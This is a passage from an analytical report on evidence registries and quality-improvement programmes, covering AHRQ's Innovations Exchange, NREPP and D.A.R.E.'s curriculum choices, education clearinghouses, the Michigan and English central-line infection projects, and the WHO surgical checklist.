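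The researchers attribute this to the doctors' existing beliefs. Many thought they should find and treat any bacterial infection, whereas the guideline described tonsillitis as an illness that usually clears up without treatment. Doctors tested patients with only one or two of the signs, or used a blood test that the guideline did not recommend. The chest guideline included the same blood test and fitted what they already did.

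The interviews rely on doctors' own accounts of their practice rather than records of it. Vague guidelines are also hard to disobey, because a doctor who relies on personal judgment can hardly contradict a guideline that allows it. So the chest guideline may have seemed well followed partly because it required less. The interviews still support the Dutch study's finding that a clash with existing beliefs is a serious obstacle, and they suggest that clear wording does not overcome it.

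Doctors rarely say they distrust the evidence behind guidelines. In *Perceived barriers to guideline adherence*, a 2011 survey of 260 Dutch family doctors, 94% believed their national guidelines had sound evidence behind them, while 35% found it difficult to change their routines to follow them. Evidence may affect adherence more where specialists dispute it. *Clinical practice guideline adherence in oncology* (2022) reports that Australian cancer clinicians relied on their own judgment when the research was still emerging or when guidelines disagreed.

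The American clearinghouse raised its standard for evidence, which probably helps a little with both the quality of guidelines and their use. Its entry rules did not cover whether a recommendation was clear enough to act on or how far it departed from current practice. Specialists in medical computing had suggested to Bieber-Tregear and colleagues that the clearinghouse rate how easily users could put each guideline into practice. The Dutch evidence suggests this would have been a good idea, as long as people treated a low rating for a sound but unwelcome guideline as a sign that it needed extra support rather than a reason to choose an easier one.

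### Six conditions for an innovation

A guideline tells a doctor how to treat an illness, but many problems in health care are about organisation, such as patients who cannot get an appointment. The Innovations Exchange collected solutions to these. AHRQ's *Supporting Statement Part A* (2014), a filing that asked for permission to go on collecting information, lists six conditions for entry:

1. The innovation concerned the way patients receive care, or health policy.
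2. It aimed to improve at least one aspect of the quality of care.
3. It was new for its setting or for the patients it served.
4. Information about it was publicly available.
5. The innovator, or a representative, would contribute information.
6. There was "reason to believe" that it would be effective.

The Exchange excluded new products, educational programmes, clinical treatments and anything with no evidence of effect. The sixth condition still set a low standard, far below what registries of social programmes usually require. The standard was low because new ideas have seldom been tested in trials, and a repository that waited for trials would mostly list old ideas.

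The Exchange dealt with the weak evidence by labelling it. It rated the evidence for each entry as strong, moderate or suggestive, and included a description of the evaluation. AHRQ's *Innovation Profiles Column Definitions* explains that the rating reflected how well the evidence showed that the innovation, and not something else, had produced the results. This was more than the guideline clearinghouse offered for most of the time it operated. But the lowest label, "suggestive", still sounds mildly encouraging, and a busy manager could easily read it as a recommendation.

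In a typical year the staff expected to consider 84 innovations, only eight of them sent in unprompted, by e-mail. They found the others in journals, conference proceedings, news reports and the records of government programmes and foundations, and chose them to cover a range of settings and patients. They interviewed each innovator by telephone for about 75 minutes and wrote a profile, which the innovator reviewed and approved. They published about 75 of the 84.

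Staff searched for entries, so the collection did not depend on which hospitals had time to promote themselves. But staff could find only what somebody had already publicised, and the fourth condition made prior publicity a requirement. Journals and conferences favour projects that worked, so the Exchange inherited their selection bias. AHRQ also gave priority to projects it had funded, although it said the site was not meant to be a showcase for them.

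### A place for failures

The Exchange also invited reports of "Innovation Attempts", which could have corrected this bias. It labelled them clearly and kept them separate from the successes. AHRQ's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines them as projects that hospitals could not implement or sustain, that did not achieve the desired results, or that had unexpected bad effects. Each report described the problem, the plan, the results and the lessons, so another hospital could avoid repeating the mistake.

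Reporting failures is a good idea, but the Exchange gave innovators little reason to do it. Unlike pilots who report mistakes to NASA, they got no confidentiality, and the site normally published a name and contact details so that strangers could get in touch. The Exchange didn't pay them either. Its staff also looked for leads in places where failures seldom appear.

AHRQ expected the Exchange to hold 825 entries by 2014, but its filing does not divide them into successes and attempts. AHRQ's downloadable data files label each attempt, but they were not accessible for this report, so the proportion of failures is unknown here. A count would also be incomplete, because the Exchange archived an entry when its innovator left and nobody replaced them as a contact. For those entries, the column that distinguishes attempts from successes contains only "Archived profile".

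The only regular follow-up was a yearly e-mail in which staff asked each innovator for new results. They reclassified the entry if a success had turned into a failure. Many repositories do less than this. But a programme may well collapse because its champion has left, and then nobody would be left to answer the e-mail.

### How the entries measured success

In *Patient Surveys Are Used Most Often to Assess Health Care Innovations*, Qureshi and Quigley (2024) reviewed 348 entries in which innovators had asked patients for their opinion. In 65% of them, the innovators asked only after introducing the change. If 90% of patients are happy with a new appointment system, that may be an improvement or a decline, depending on how many were happy with the old one.

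The surveys were often crude. The review found 187 entries that used satisfaction surveys, which measure how pleased patients are, and 64 that used experience surveys, which record what happened, such as whether patients got an appointment when they needed one. Patients can be pleased with poor care if the staff are kind, so managers can usually learn more from experience surveys. Most of the innovators who used them had written their own questions without validating them, although AHRQ endorses a tested set. Overall ratings of care appeared in 61% of the entries and communication between patients and staff in only 12%.

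The 348 entries are only part of the collection, and some may have had better evidence on other outcomes, such as infections or readmissions. Qureshi and Quigley also found that methods had improved somewhat over time. But a hospital choosing between two ways of making care more pleasant for patients would usually have lacked reliable evidence of which worked better.

AHRQ judged the Exchange itself in much the same way. One of the Exchange's two stated goals was to get other organisations to adopt the innovations. As evidence of performance, the 2014 filing cites a survey of website visitors, whose satisfaction scores averaged close to 80 or above, compared with 75 for government sites in general. It also mentions users' comments, social media and usability tests. None of these would show whether any hospital had adopted an innovation.

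The profiles had a section for use of the innovation by other organisations, so AHRQ could have obtained better evidence by counting how many reported any. Innovators might have exaggerated, and would not have heard about every imitator, but AHRQ could have checked their reports by telephoning a sample of the named adopters.

Congress cut AHRQ's budget for 2016, and the Exchange ended on 26 September that year, according to AHRQ's *Health Care Innovations Exchange*. The agency left the website up without updating it until the software became too old to run. Visitors could still read about hundreds of innovations then, but nobody was asking the innovators whether they still used them.

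## Registries of proven programmes and the D.A.R.E. drug lessons

The Innovations Exchange accepted ideas with little evidence behind them and labelled them accordingly. But registries of social programmes, such as parenting courses and drug-prevention lessons, usually look for ones that researchers have tested against a comparison group, and have outside reviewers judge the results.

A prominent American example was the National Registry of Evidence-based Programs and Practices (NREPP), which covered mental health and substance abuse. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a federal agency, started it in 1997 and suspended it two decades later. SAMHSA's *About NREPP* says the registry was meant to help people find tested programmes that suited their needs and to shorten the delay between research and practice.

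### Programmes with someone to nominate them

The registry began as a ranking of drug-prevention programmes that experts thought well of. After SAMHSA relaunched it in 2007, reviewers scored the quality of each programme's research and, separately, how ready the programme was for other organisations to use. They gave no overall grade, because SAMHSA wanted schools and clinics to decide for themselves which programmes suited them. Entries also covered harmful side effects, attempts to repeat the results, and adaptations for different cultures.

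*Has the National Registry of Evidence-based Programs and Practices lost its way?* (Children's Mental Health Network, 2017) includes a summary of the registry's entry standard by Dennis Gorman, an epidemiologist at Texas A&M University. A programme needed an evaluation with a comparison group, randomised or not, that showed an effect on at least one relevant outcome. The developer also had to have published the results in a journal article or a full evaluation report.

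The "at least one" condition is generous. Suppose a programme does nothing and its evaluators measure ten unrelated outcomes. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one will is $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or about 22%. After three such evaluations it is 53%. Real outcomes are correlated, since a pupil who drinks less may also smoke less, and this lowers the figures. Even so, a programme that did nothing had a fair chance of qualifying if its developer kept evaluating it.

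Developers also largely decided which programmes the registry considered. SAMHSA's funding was irregular, so in the early years the registry relied on developers to nominate their own programmes. This favoured packaged products, because a counselling technique that nobody owns has no developer to nominate it. *A Review of Mental Health Interventions in SAMHSA's National Registry* (Hennessy and Green-Hennessy, 2011) examined the 91 mental health programmes listed in May 2010 and found that 52% used proprietary materials and training. More than half aimed to promote mental health rather than treat illness.

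### Stricter ratings and thinner reviews

SAMHSA changed the rules again in 2015. The registry's staff now calculated the size of each effect and its margin of error, while reviewers scored the quality of the research. The registry combined these to rate each outcome "effective", "promising", "ineffective" or "inconclusive". According to SAMHSA's *Review Process*, an "effective" rating required strong evidence, a clear theory of how the programme worked, and a margin of error wholly within the favourable range.

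That looks stricter, but other changes made the review less strict. SAMHSA gave priority to programmes with positive results, which can make a useless practice look good. The registry's contractor chose which studies the reviewers saw. The number of reviewers fell from four to one or two, and SAMHSA dropped some of its minimum requirements for research quality.

Gorman examined the 113 programmes the registry added between September 2015 and January 2017. For 14% of them, the evidence was a single report that had not been peer reviewed, and another 45% relied mainly on a single journal article, according to a *Washington Post* story quoted by the Social Innovation Research Center. Gorman concluded that the registry was not screening out weak programmes, and also criticised its handling of conflicts of interest.

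On 28 December 2017 SAMHSA told the contractor it was ending the contract. The agency's head, Elinore McCance-Katz, explained the decision two weeks later. She called the registry a "biased, self-selected series of interventions" and complained that searches for schizophrenia or for medication to treat opioid addiction found little or nothing.

Green-Hennessy published a reply in 2018. She disclosed that she was the widow and former collaborator of Kevin Hennessy, who had developed the 2007 version. That gave her a reason to defend it, but her argument rests mostly on counts that anyone could have checked on the registry's website.

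| Rules used to review the programme | Programmes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 rules only | 246 | 51% |
| Both | 110 | 23% |
| 2015 rules only | 123 | 26% |
| All | 479 | 100% |

Gorman had criticised reviews done under the 2015 rules, and three-quarters of the programmes had a review under the older rules. For programmes reviewed under both, the older review cited an average of 3.0 references and the newer one 2.0. Green-Hennessy also found 26 programmes relevant to opioid misuse, most of them involving medication, and 35 for serious mental illness.

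Green-Hennessy was right that McCance-Katz had blamed the whole registry for faults that SAMHSA introduced in 2015. But three references per programme is still not many, especially as several papers can come from one experiment. McCance-Katz's criticism of self-selection was also reasonable, and Green-Hennessy partly conceded it when she described the early bias towards proprietary programmes.

SAMHSA's replacement, an online resource centre, did not obviously raise the standard. By Green-Hennessy's count, nearly half of its 138 resources in April 2018 were guidelines or expert consensus. Eleven of its 44 mental health resources were SAMHSA's own web pages, which recommended treatments as evidence-based without citing any studies.

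### "Listed" as a selling point

If a programme's outcomes were all rated "inconclusive", SAMHSA gave it no profile on the registry's site but still listed it by name. The agency hoped the new category would stop people from treating a listing as an endorsement. Green-Hennessy found three such programmes that were still being advertised as listed a year later, which was true but which a school would probably have misunderstood.

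Journalists made the same mistake. Scientific American's *Trump Administration Halts Program That Evaluates Substance Abuse and Behavioral Health Therapies* described all 453 programmes on the site as rigorously shown to be effective, although the ratings included "ineffective". It quoted a physician who called the registry "a gold seal of approval". Librarians and policymakers had treated the guideline clearinghouse similarly. Makers of AI tools have the same incentive to advertise a listing.

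### How D.A.R.E. chose a new curriculum

The most far-reaching adoption of a programme from the registry was probably by Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.), in which police officers teach schoolchildren to refuse drugs. The Los Angeles police and school district started D.A.R.E. in 1983, and by 1994 it had reached all 50 states. It spread mostly by word of mouth, well before there was any good evidence that it worked.

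CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's registry of programmes, rates the original D.A.R.E. lessons ineffective, based on two studies that followed pupils in Illinois for two years and in Kentucky for five. Neither study found that pupils who took the lessons ended up using less alcohol or tobacco than those who did not, and the Kentucky study found no difference in marijuana use either.

D.A.R.E. then helped a charitable foundation test a new curriculum, Take Charge of Your Life, which also failed. Frank Pegueros, D.A.R.E.'s president, remembers that the results were good for four years but had faded by the seventh. Caputi and McLellan, two researchers who later reviewed D.A.R.E.'s evidence, say that pupils who took the course went on to use more drugs and alcohol.

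After two failures, D.A.R.E. looked for a programme "already certified as evidence-based", according to *Fidelity of D.A.R.E. Officers’ Delivery of “keepin’ it REAL”*. Pegueros told ADAW, a trade newsletter on alcoholism and drug abuse, in 2017 that D.A.R.E. found nine candidates on the registry and rejected eight because of their training. School districts sent staff to learn the curriculum, and the staff then taught only parts of it. The ninth was *keepin' it REAL*, a set of ten lessons for middle-school pupils, aged about 11 to 14. REAL stands for refuse, explain, avoid and leave, four ways of turning down drugs.

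*Public Health Implications of Cannabis Legalization* gives a more flattering account, in which D.A.R.E. chose the programme for its strong results and its multicultural approach. Both accounts may be partly true. It is also sensible to consider training, because lessons that teachers skip cannot work. But by Pegueros's account, D.A.R.E. did not choose among the nine programmes by the size of their effects.

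### From middle school to elementary school

The main evidence for *keepin' it REAL* came from a randomised trial in 1998 and 1999 with about 6,000 pupils in 35 Phoenix middle schools. Three-quarters of the pupils were Latino, and most came from poor families. Fourteen months after the lessons, pupils in the programme reported less recent substance use than those in the comparison schools, and the difference was clearest for alcohol. The developers had also run public service announcements, which 57% of the programme's pupils and 30% of the others saw, so the trial tested lessons and advertising together.

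The registry listed the programme in 2006 and cited four papers. All four seem to have come from the Phoenix trial, since results from the programme's other trials appeared later. Someone counting references would have treated one experiment as four pieces of evidence.

D.A.R.E. licensed the curriculum in 2008 and introduced it in middle schools the following year, with police officers teaching it. But most D.A.R.E. pupils were in elementary school. In 2012 D.A.R.E. introduced a version for them that it had written with the curriculum's developers.

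By then the developers had tried the programme on fifth graders, who are about ten years old. *Immediate and Short-Term Effects of the 5th Grade Version* (Hecht, Elek and colleagues, 2008) reported early results from a trial in 29 schools. Pupils learned more ways to refuse drugs, but their drug use was no lower. A 2011 paper from the same trial found that adding fifth-grade lessons to the seventh-grade ones worked no better than the seventh-grade lessons alone, and worked worse for alcohol and tobacco.

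| Version | Teachers | Evidence on drug use |
|---|---|---|
| Original, middle school | School staff | Lower use after 14 months in one large trial |
| Early fifth-grade version | School staff | No reduction in one large trial |
| D.A.R.E., middle school | Police | No published study by April 2016 |
| D.A.R.E., elementary school | Police | No published study by April 2016 |

In their review of this evidence, Caputi and McLellan screened 677 abstracts and found 11 relevant studies, nine of them co-written by the programme's developers. The two independent studies each had about 70 participants, in Texas settings such as schools for pupils with disciplinary problems. Caputi and McLellan objected that D.A.R.E. was teaching the lessons to a national and mostly younger audience, although the good results came from older, mainly Latino pupils in the Southwest. They concluded only that nobody had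 shown that D.A.R.E.'s version works.

The elementary version puts more emphasis than the failed one on general social and emotional skills, such as making decisions and handling stress, so it might do better. But the earlier failure was a good reason to test it before giving it to children across the country.

The registry did some good here, because it gave D.A.R.E., the largest drug-education organisation in America, a reason to replace its own lessons with ones that had at least one encouraging trial. But D.A.R.E. chose the new lessons more because they were listed than because of the evidence for them. If it had followed the evidence, it would have compared the nine programmes' results and treated the move to younger children as an experiment.

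### A comparison group made from a formula

The first test of D.A.R.E.'s elementary version came five years after its introduction. *Coming to the New D.A.R.E* (Day, Miller-Day and colleagues, 2017) compared 943 sixth graders in classes with and without the lessons. D.A.R.E. paid for the study, and two of the programme's developers co-wrote it. Pupils who took the lessons improved in decision-making and in resisting peer pressure. The researchers did not assign schools at random and did not test for an effect on drug use because so few children that age used drugs.

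*D.A.R.E./keepin’ it REAL elementary curriculum* (Hansen, Beamon and colleagues, 2023) did look at drug use, again under a contract with D.A.R.E. Supporters often cite this study. The researchers surveyed 6,122 fifth graders in nine states before the lessons, but the pandemic closed schools, and only 1,486 completed a usable survey a year later. Of these, 1.8% had drunk alcohol in the past month, against 9.7% in the comparison group.

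The comparison group did not consist of real children. For each pupil, the researchers created a "virtual control" and estimated how that imaginary child would have developed without the lessons. They scored each pupil's attitudes to drugs from 0 to 10 and used 25 older studies to predict how such a score declines with age. They then turned the score $P$ and the age in months $A$ into a probability of drinking:

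$$p = \frac{e^{t}}{1+e^{t}}, \qquad t = 1.361 - 2.421\,P + 0.014\,P A$$

Hansen and colleagues give the example of a girl aged 127 months with a score of 8.97. The formula gives her virtual control a 1.2% chance of drinking at the start. Ten months later, the control's predicted score falls to 8.73 and its chance of drinking rises to 4.6%. If the score stays at 8.97 and only the age changes, the chance still rises to 4.1%. Most of the increase therefore comes from the assumption that ten months of age more than triples the risk.

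That assumption is shaky. The researchers estimated the formula from the pupils' own first survey by comparing older and younger children in the same grade. At most about 100 of those children had drunk recently. The older ones include some who have repeated a year, and they may differ from their classmates in more than age. Drinking among the real pupils hardly changed, from 1.7% to 1.8%, so the whole benefit depends on the rise predicted for hypothetical children.

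Real comparison pupils would also have lived through the school closures, when there were fewer parties to drink at. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge the heavy loss of pupils and say that attitudes predicted drinking much less well in this sample than in the older studies. They defend the method by pointing out that schools without any such programme are hard to recruit, but this does not make the estimate reliable.

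D.A.R.E.'s advertising omits these doubts. A flyer, D.A.R.E.'s *Keepin it Real*, says the study shows that the elementary curriculum is "Evidence-based, Successful and Effective". It also claims a statistically significant reduction in cigarette smoking, but the published paper gives no estimate of this because too few pupils smoked.

### Twelve clearinghouses, few shared verdicts

CrimeSolutions also reviewed three studies of *keepin' it REAL* and judged the evidence inconclusive. A school could therefore have found the curriculum on one federal list of evidence-based programmes and an inconclusive rating for it on another.

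Such disagreement is common. Wadhwa, Zheng and Cook (2024), in *How Consistent Are Meanings of “Evidence-Based”?*, compared 12 clearinghouses that rate educational programmes. Sparks (2024), in *What Does ‘Evidence-Based’ Mean?*, reports that 83% of the nearly 1,360 programmes had a rating from only one clearinghouse, and that fewer than a third of the rest had consistent ratings. Two or more clearinghouses therefore agreed on fewer than 80 programmes.

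When the clearinghouses did agree, they usually agreed that a programme did not work. This agreement is only slightly reassuring, because if most programmes fall short of most standards, two clearinghouses will often reject the same one even if their judgments are weakly related.

The clearinghouses differ on whether a study must be randomised, how many pupils it needs, how long it must follow them and which outcomes count. Five of them reviewed Peer-Assisted Learning Strategies, in which pupils tutor each other in reading and maths. One recommended it and another called it promising. A third recommended only the maths part, a fourth found neither part promising, and the fifth recommended it only for some purposes.

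Some of these verdicts are compatible, since a programme can improve maths without improving reading. A careful reader could learn a lot from comparing them. But the company selling the programme, or a school that only needs to show its choice is "evidence-based", can pick the most favourable verdict.

### What schools choose

American law requires improvement plans for the lowest-performing schools to include evidence-based interventions, which gives schools a reason to look for that label. A single favourable study can be enough for an intervention to qualify. An analysis in Education Week (2021) of a district office and four schools found that over three years, 70% of their federal Title I money, which is meant for schools with many poor pupils, went to programmes and practices backed by just one study.

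There is little research on whether schools choose the better-rated programmes. The closest good study is *When Educators Are the Learners* (Forbes and Gordon, 2012), which covers Texas schools that won federal grants between 2000 and 2005 to hire reform consultants. The schools could choose among many firms, and Forbes and Gordon tested whether a school was more likely to pick a firm if test results had risen unusually fast at nearby schools that had already hired it.

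Schools strongly preferred firms that other schools in their district had used, whether or not results had improved there. Similarly, American cities kept nudges mainly when they fitted into an existing letter. The schools' preference may be sensible, because a district that already works with a firm saves time and money on setting up. Schools also appeared to favour firms with better results, but there were so many firms and so few grants that this could have been chance.

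The study measured local test results, not clearinghouse ratings, so it is only indirect evidence about registries. Ratings could not have helped these schools much anyway. When Forbes and Gordon searched the federal What Works Clearinghouse in 2011 for anything related to academic achievement, they found 71 entries, and only five had both a reasonable amount of evidence and a clearly positive effect. Schools also had little incentive under the grant rules to use research. In one 2004 competition, the use of up-to-date research and effective practice counted for two points out of 100.

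Oversight has been weak more recently too. GAO's *K-12 Education* (2024) estimated that only 42% of improvement plans appeared to meet all three requirements it examined, including the requirement for evidence-based interventions. The federal Department of Education had been letting states and districts choose which plans it reviewed, much as host countries chose which reactors international inspectors saw. After GAO objected, the department agreed to choose the plans itself from spring 2024.

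## Hospital improvement networks: from Michigan to England

In a *quality improvement collaborative*, teams from many hospitals adopt the same practices together, meet to compare experiences and keep measuring their results, whereas a school that picks a programme from a registry usually has to make it work alone. The best-known collaborative is the Keystone project, in which 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, tried to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines.

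A central line is a tube that runs through a large vein and ends near the heart. Staff use it to give drugs and fluids, but bacteria can get in the same way. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cites estimates of 80,000 such infections a year in American intensive care units, causing up to 28,000 deaths.

### Five practices and a monthly count

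The project, which AHRQ largely funded, did not invent any new practices. Its leaders took five from national guidelines, choosing those that seemed to prevent the most infections and to be easiest to introduce:

1. Wash hands.
2. Use full sterile barriers, such as a gown, gloves and large drapes, when inserting the line.
3. Clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic.
4. Avoid the vein in the groin if possible.
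5. Remove lines that the patient no longer needs.

At least one doctor and one nurse led the work in each unit. Units put all the supplies on one cart and used a checklist. Staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step, except in emergencies. The leaders also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. At the launch, 13 of the 67 hospitals included it in their central-line kits. Six weeks after the letter, 43 stocked it in their central-line carts.

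Every month, an infection-control specialist from outside the unit reported its infections and catheter-days, the total number of days patients had a catheter in place. The project therefore had an outcome measure that did not depend on the staff being assessed, which few repositories have.

The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The estimated reduction was 66% in a statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals. The median unit's rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months and stayed there. AHRQ reports that the improvement lasted at least another 18 months.

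The fall in the average infection rate is better evidence of improvement than the median of zero, because the units were small. A typical unit had about 500 catheter-days in three months. At the final average rate, that would produce an average of 0.7 infections, and about half of all quarters would have none by chance. The median could therefore be zero while infections were still occurring.

The study had no comparison figures from units that did not take part, though Pronovost and colleagues argued that infections had not fallen as sharply outside Michigan. Forty-eight participating units supplied no baseline figures, mostly because they started the new practices immediately, but the result was similar among the 53 that reported continuously from the beginning. Nobody observed whether staff followed the five practices, so the study could not show which of them mattered. Pronovost acknowledged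 that the extra attention to infections might have caused the decline.

Later research makes a real effect more likely. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of 95 Keystone hospitals with 364 others in the region. Deaths in hospital fell more in the Keystone group, but deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more. It also cites a randomised trial outside Michigan, in which hospitals using the programme reduced infections faster than the general trend.

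### What the protocol left out

Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) argue in *Explaining Michigan* that crediting Michigan's success to a simple checklist, as popular accounts often did, leaves out most of what happened. They compare a hospital that copies only the checklist to the islanders in a story by the physicist Richard Feynman, who built imitation runways and waited for planes to land.

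The written protocol left out much of what they consider important. It called for meetings every six months, but not for the cocktail hour or the T-shirts listing every participating hospital. The meetings were residential workshops attended by as many as 500 people. Over time, the hospital teams increasingly ran the sessions themselves and talked openly about problems such as colleagues who refused to cooperate. The leaders told the story of Josie King, an 18-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They wanted staff to stop seeing these infections as an unavoidable part of intensive care.

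The project's leaders also applied some pressure. If a unit did not send its data, they contacted the hospital's chief executive and, if that failed, asked the unit to withdraw. No unit withdrew. The leaders also invited nurses to phone them if a doctor insisted on inserting a line improperly. No nurse called for that reason, but some found it useful to be able to threaten to. A few doctors phoned to complain that the project was inciting the nurses to revolt.

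Each hospital could compare its infection rate with the others' anonymous figures, and some teams chose to identify themselves so they could discuss the differences. The nuclear industry's private grading of plants similarly relies on professionals not wanting to look worse than their peers.

The explanation is plausible, but Dixon-Woods and colleagues developed it after the project had ended, and two of them had helped to run it. Nobody had studied the units while the work was going on. A sceptic could reasonably say that the units improved because they began stocking the right antiseptic, and that the T-shirts made no difference.

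### England joins in stages

In April 2009 England's National Patient Safety Agency started Matching Michigan, a two-year programme to bring infections down to Michigan's level. Of the country's 223 intensive care units, 215 submitted data. They joined in four successive groups so the evaluators could compare units already in the programme with those still waiting to join.

In adult units, the average rate fell from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group to 1.48 across all groups, a 60% reduction. Julian Bion, the programme's clinical lead, called this "a very impressive result" in a report by Infection Control Today.

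| | Michigan | England, adult units |
|---|---|---|
| Average infections per 1,000 catheter-days at the start | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| Average at the end | 1.4 | 1.48 |
| Units waiting to join, for comparison | None analysed | Three later groups |
| Who counted infections | Specialists from outside the unit | Each unit chose its own method |
| Meetings | Every six months, all units together | Two training days for each group |

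The staggered start made the result look much less impressive. When each new group joined, its infection rate was already close to the level the previous group had reached after training. Improvement did not speed up after staff learned the new practices. Infections that patients had acquired before reaching intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell in parallel with those it did. Units that attended both training days did no better than those that missed one.

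The evaluators concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider trend. English hospitals had been under heavy pressure for years to reduce infections, and the health department had been promoting nearly the same central-line practices since 2007. Bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, had halved since 2008.

If the English evaluators had used Michigan's before-and-after design, they would have reported a 60% improvement. They acknowledged this, noting that the programme had worked by the measures most studies in the field used. A practice repository that accepted before-and-after results would have listed the programme.

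But the programme may have done more than the comparison suggests. The waiting units could read about the practices on a public website, and some may have tried harder because they knew they would join later. If so, the programme caused part of the general trend. England also began with half Michigan's infection rate, which left less room to improve.

### Inside the English units

While the programme was running, Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 intensive care units, 17 of which were taking part, and interviewed 98 staff. Staff in one of the 17 said the programme had transformed their work. In five, it had strengthened existing efforts, and in the other 11, staff gave it little credit.

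Staff in those 11 units were not necessarily neglecting infections, since chlorhexidine and good handwashing were routine almost everywhere, including in the two units that had not joined the programme. One consultant said the only new thing seemed to be wearing a hat. In another unit, someone had crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and written "Exceeding Michigan".

The checklist did not transfer well. It was meant to let a nurse catch a mistake while the doctor was inserting the line, but only eight of the 17 units understood this, and only two consistently used it that way. Other units filled it in afterwards as a record. That could hardly have prevented the practice described by one junior doctor, who inserted lines with nothing but a pair of gloves because a consultant did it that way and allowed no other.

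England also did not recreate Michigan's community. Units did not meet again after their two training days, and the organisers dropped the teleconferences because few people joined. Because a government agency ran the programme, some staff saw it as one more order from above and suspected that managers would use the data against them. Only three of the 17 units displayed their infection rates for staff to see.

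A unit's own infection data could help or hinder improvement. In the transformed unit, staff learned from the figures that they had a problem. A determined young consultant then persuaded senior colleagues to follow the checklist and let nurses correct them, and infections fell to zero. Elsewhere, staff dismissed high rates as bad data or took low rates as proof that they need not change, even when nobody had counted carefully enough to know whether the rates were really low.

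These categories are based on what staff believed had influenced them, and people may underrate an official programme they resent. Each visit also covered only one point in time, so the researchers could have missed later changes. But the observations of the checklist don't depend on opinions of the programme, and they show that a hospital can formally adopt a practice while losing the part that was meant to make it work.

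### What counts as an infection

Hospitals counted infections differently, although they all had the same two definitions and the programme accepted either. A *catheter-associated* infection required one positive sample and a doctor's judgement that the line was the source. A *catheter-related* infection required matching bacteria in two samples, one from the line and one from elsewhere in the body. Matching samples are better proof, but many laboratories were not equipped to test for them, so about two-thirds of the reported infections met only the looser definition.

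That left a lot to the doctors' judgement and habits. *What counts?* (Dixon-Woods, 2013) reports that some units left out patients whose lines had been in for only a few hours after heart surgery. This would tend to raise a unit's rate, because it removes days on which infection was unlikely. Others left out unusual patients, such as those with several lines after complex surgery, which would probably lower the rate.

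Doctors also differed in how often they looked for infection. In 17 units that let the evaluators check their data, the number of blood cultures ranged from about 5 to 40 per 100 patient-days. Some of this variation reflects how ill the patients were, but a unit that rarely takes blood cultures will find fewer infections even if its patients have just as many.

The evaluators also had outside reviewers examine the notes of 177 patients with positive blood cultures. The reviewers agreed with the unit in 94% of cases, but most of those patients clearly did not have a central-line infection, which made agreement easy. The reviewers identified 21 patients who did, and the units had reported 14 of them, or two-thirds. The numbers are small, only 17 of the 45 units invited took part, and the check could not find infections in patients who had no blood taken. Even so, these units captured a much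 larger share of infections than American hospitals' reporting systems capture of harm in general.

Dixon-Woods found little or no evidence that staff were manipulating the figures. Most of the variation had what she calls "mundane" causes, such as different laboratory routines. A unit can therefore look worse than another because it tests more. She and the Health Foundation's *Lining Up* (2013) warn against using such rates to rank or fine hospitals.

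Trends within one unit are more trustworthy as long as its habits stay the same, but a campaign against infections might itself change those habits. According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, specialists from several fields formed a group in 2011 to create a standardised national surveillance system, partly because of the variation that Matching Michigan had exposed. The system's first six years of results begin only in April 2017.

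### Sixty-four collaboratives, mostly successful

Collaboratives have covered many subjects besides central lines, from diabetes care to bedsores. A systematic review of research from 1995 to 2014 found 220 studies of them, but only 64 had a design strong enough to include. In 83% of the 64, the collaborative improved at least one of its main measures. That is an easy standard to meet, like the one the registry of mental health programmes used, but in 73% of the studies the collaborative improved at least half of its main measures.

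| Design | Studies | Improved at least one main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 10 | 60% |
| Before-and-after studies with a comparison group | 24 | 83% |
| Repeated measurements before and after, mostly without a comparison group | 30 | 90% |

The success rate was lowest in the randomised trials, which are best at ruling out a general trend as the cause of improvement. Ten trials are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is consistent with what happened in England.

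The reviewers warned that publication bias was likely, because a hospital group whose project fails has little reason to write it up. Keen hospitals are also more likely to volunteer, and most projects collected their own data without an independent audit. The reviewers' figures therefore probably overstate how often collaboratives succeed. The most common reason researchers gave for choosing a collaborative was that the method had worked elsewhere. If failures go unpublished, people can keep giving that reason however often the method fails.

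Readers may not learn enough from these studies to copy a successful project. Only three of the 64 studies fully described how the collaborative worked, including its meetings, its experts and what happened between sessions. Projects on central lines consistently did well, and infections fell by a median of 43% in seven studies. The reviewers attribute this to strong evidence for the practices, simple steps, and intensive care units' familiarity with bedside protocols. Solutions to more complicated problems may not spread so easily.

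AHRQ had sponsored collaboratives for nearly two decades when its staff, Nix, McNamara and colleagues, wrote *Learning Collaboratives*. They call the evidence for the method mixed and say it is hard to separate a collaborative's effect from other changes happening at the same time.

### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is a second test of whether a good result can be repeated elsewhere. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud, some before the anaesthetic, some before the first cut and the rest before the patient leaves the operating theatre. The team confirms, for example, that it has the right patient and has given any antibiotics on time.

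Haynes and colleagues tried the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, rich and poor, and reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009 that deaths had fallen by almost half. Hospitals around the world adopted it, and in 2010 Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. In a 2014 paper in the same journal, Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 Ontario hospitals.

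| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The margin of error for deaths ranges from a fall of about a fifth to a slight rise, so there may have been a modest benefit, but not one as large as in the original study. Ontario's hospitals also started with half the death rate of the first eight hospitals, so they had less room to improve.

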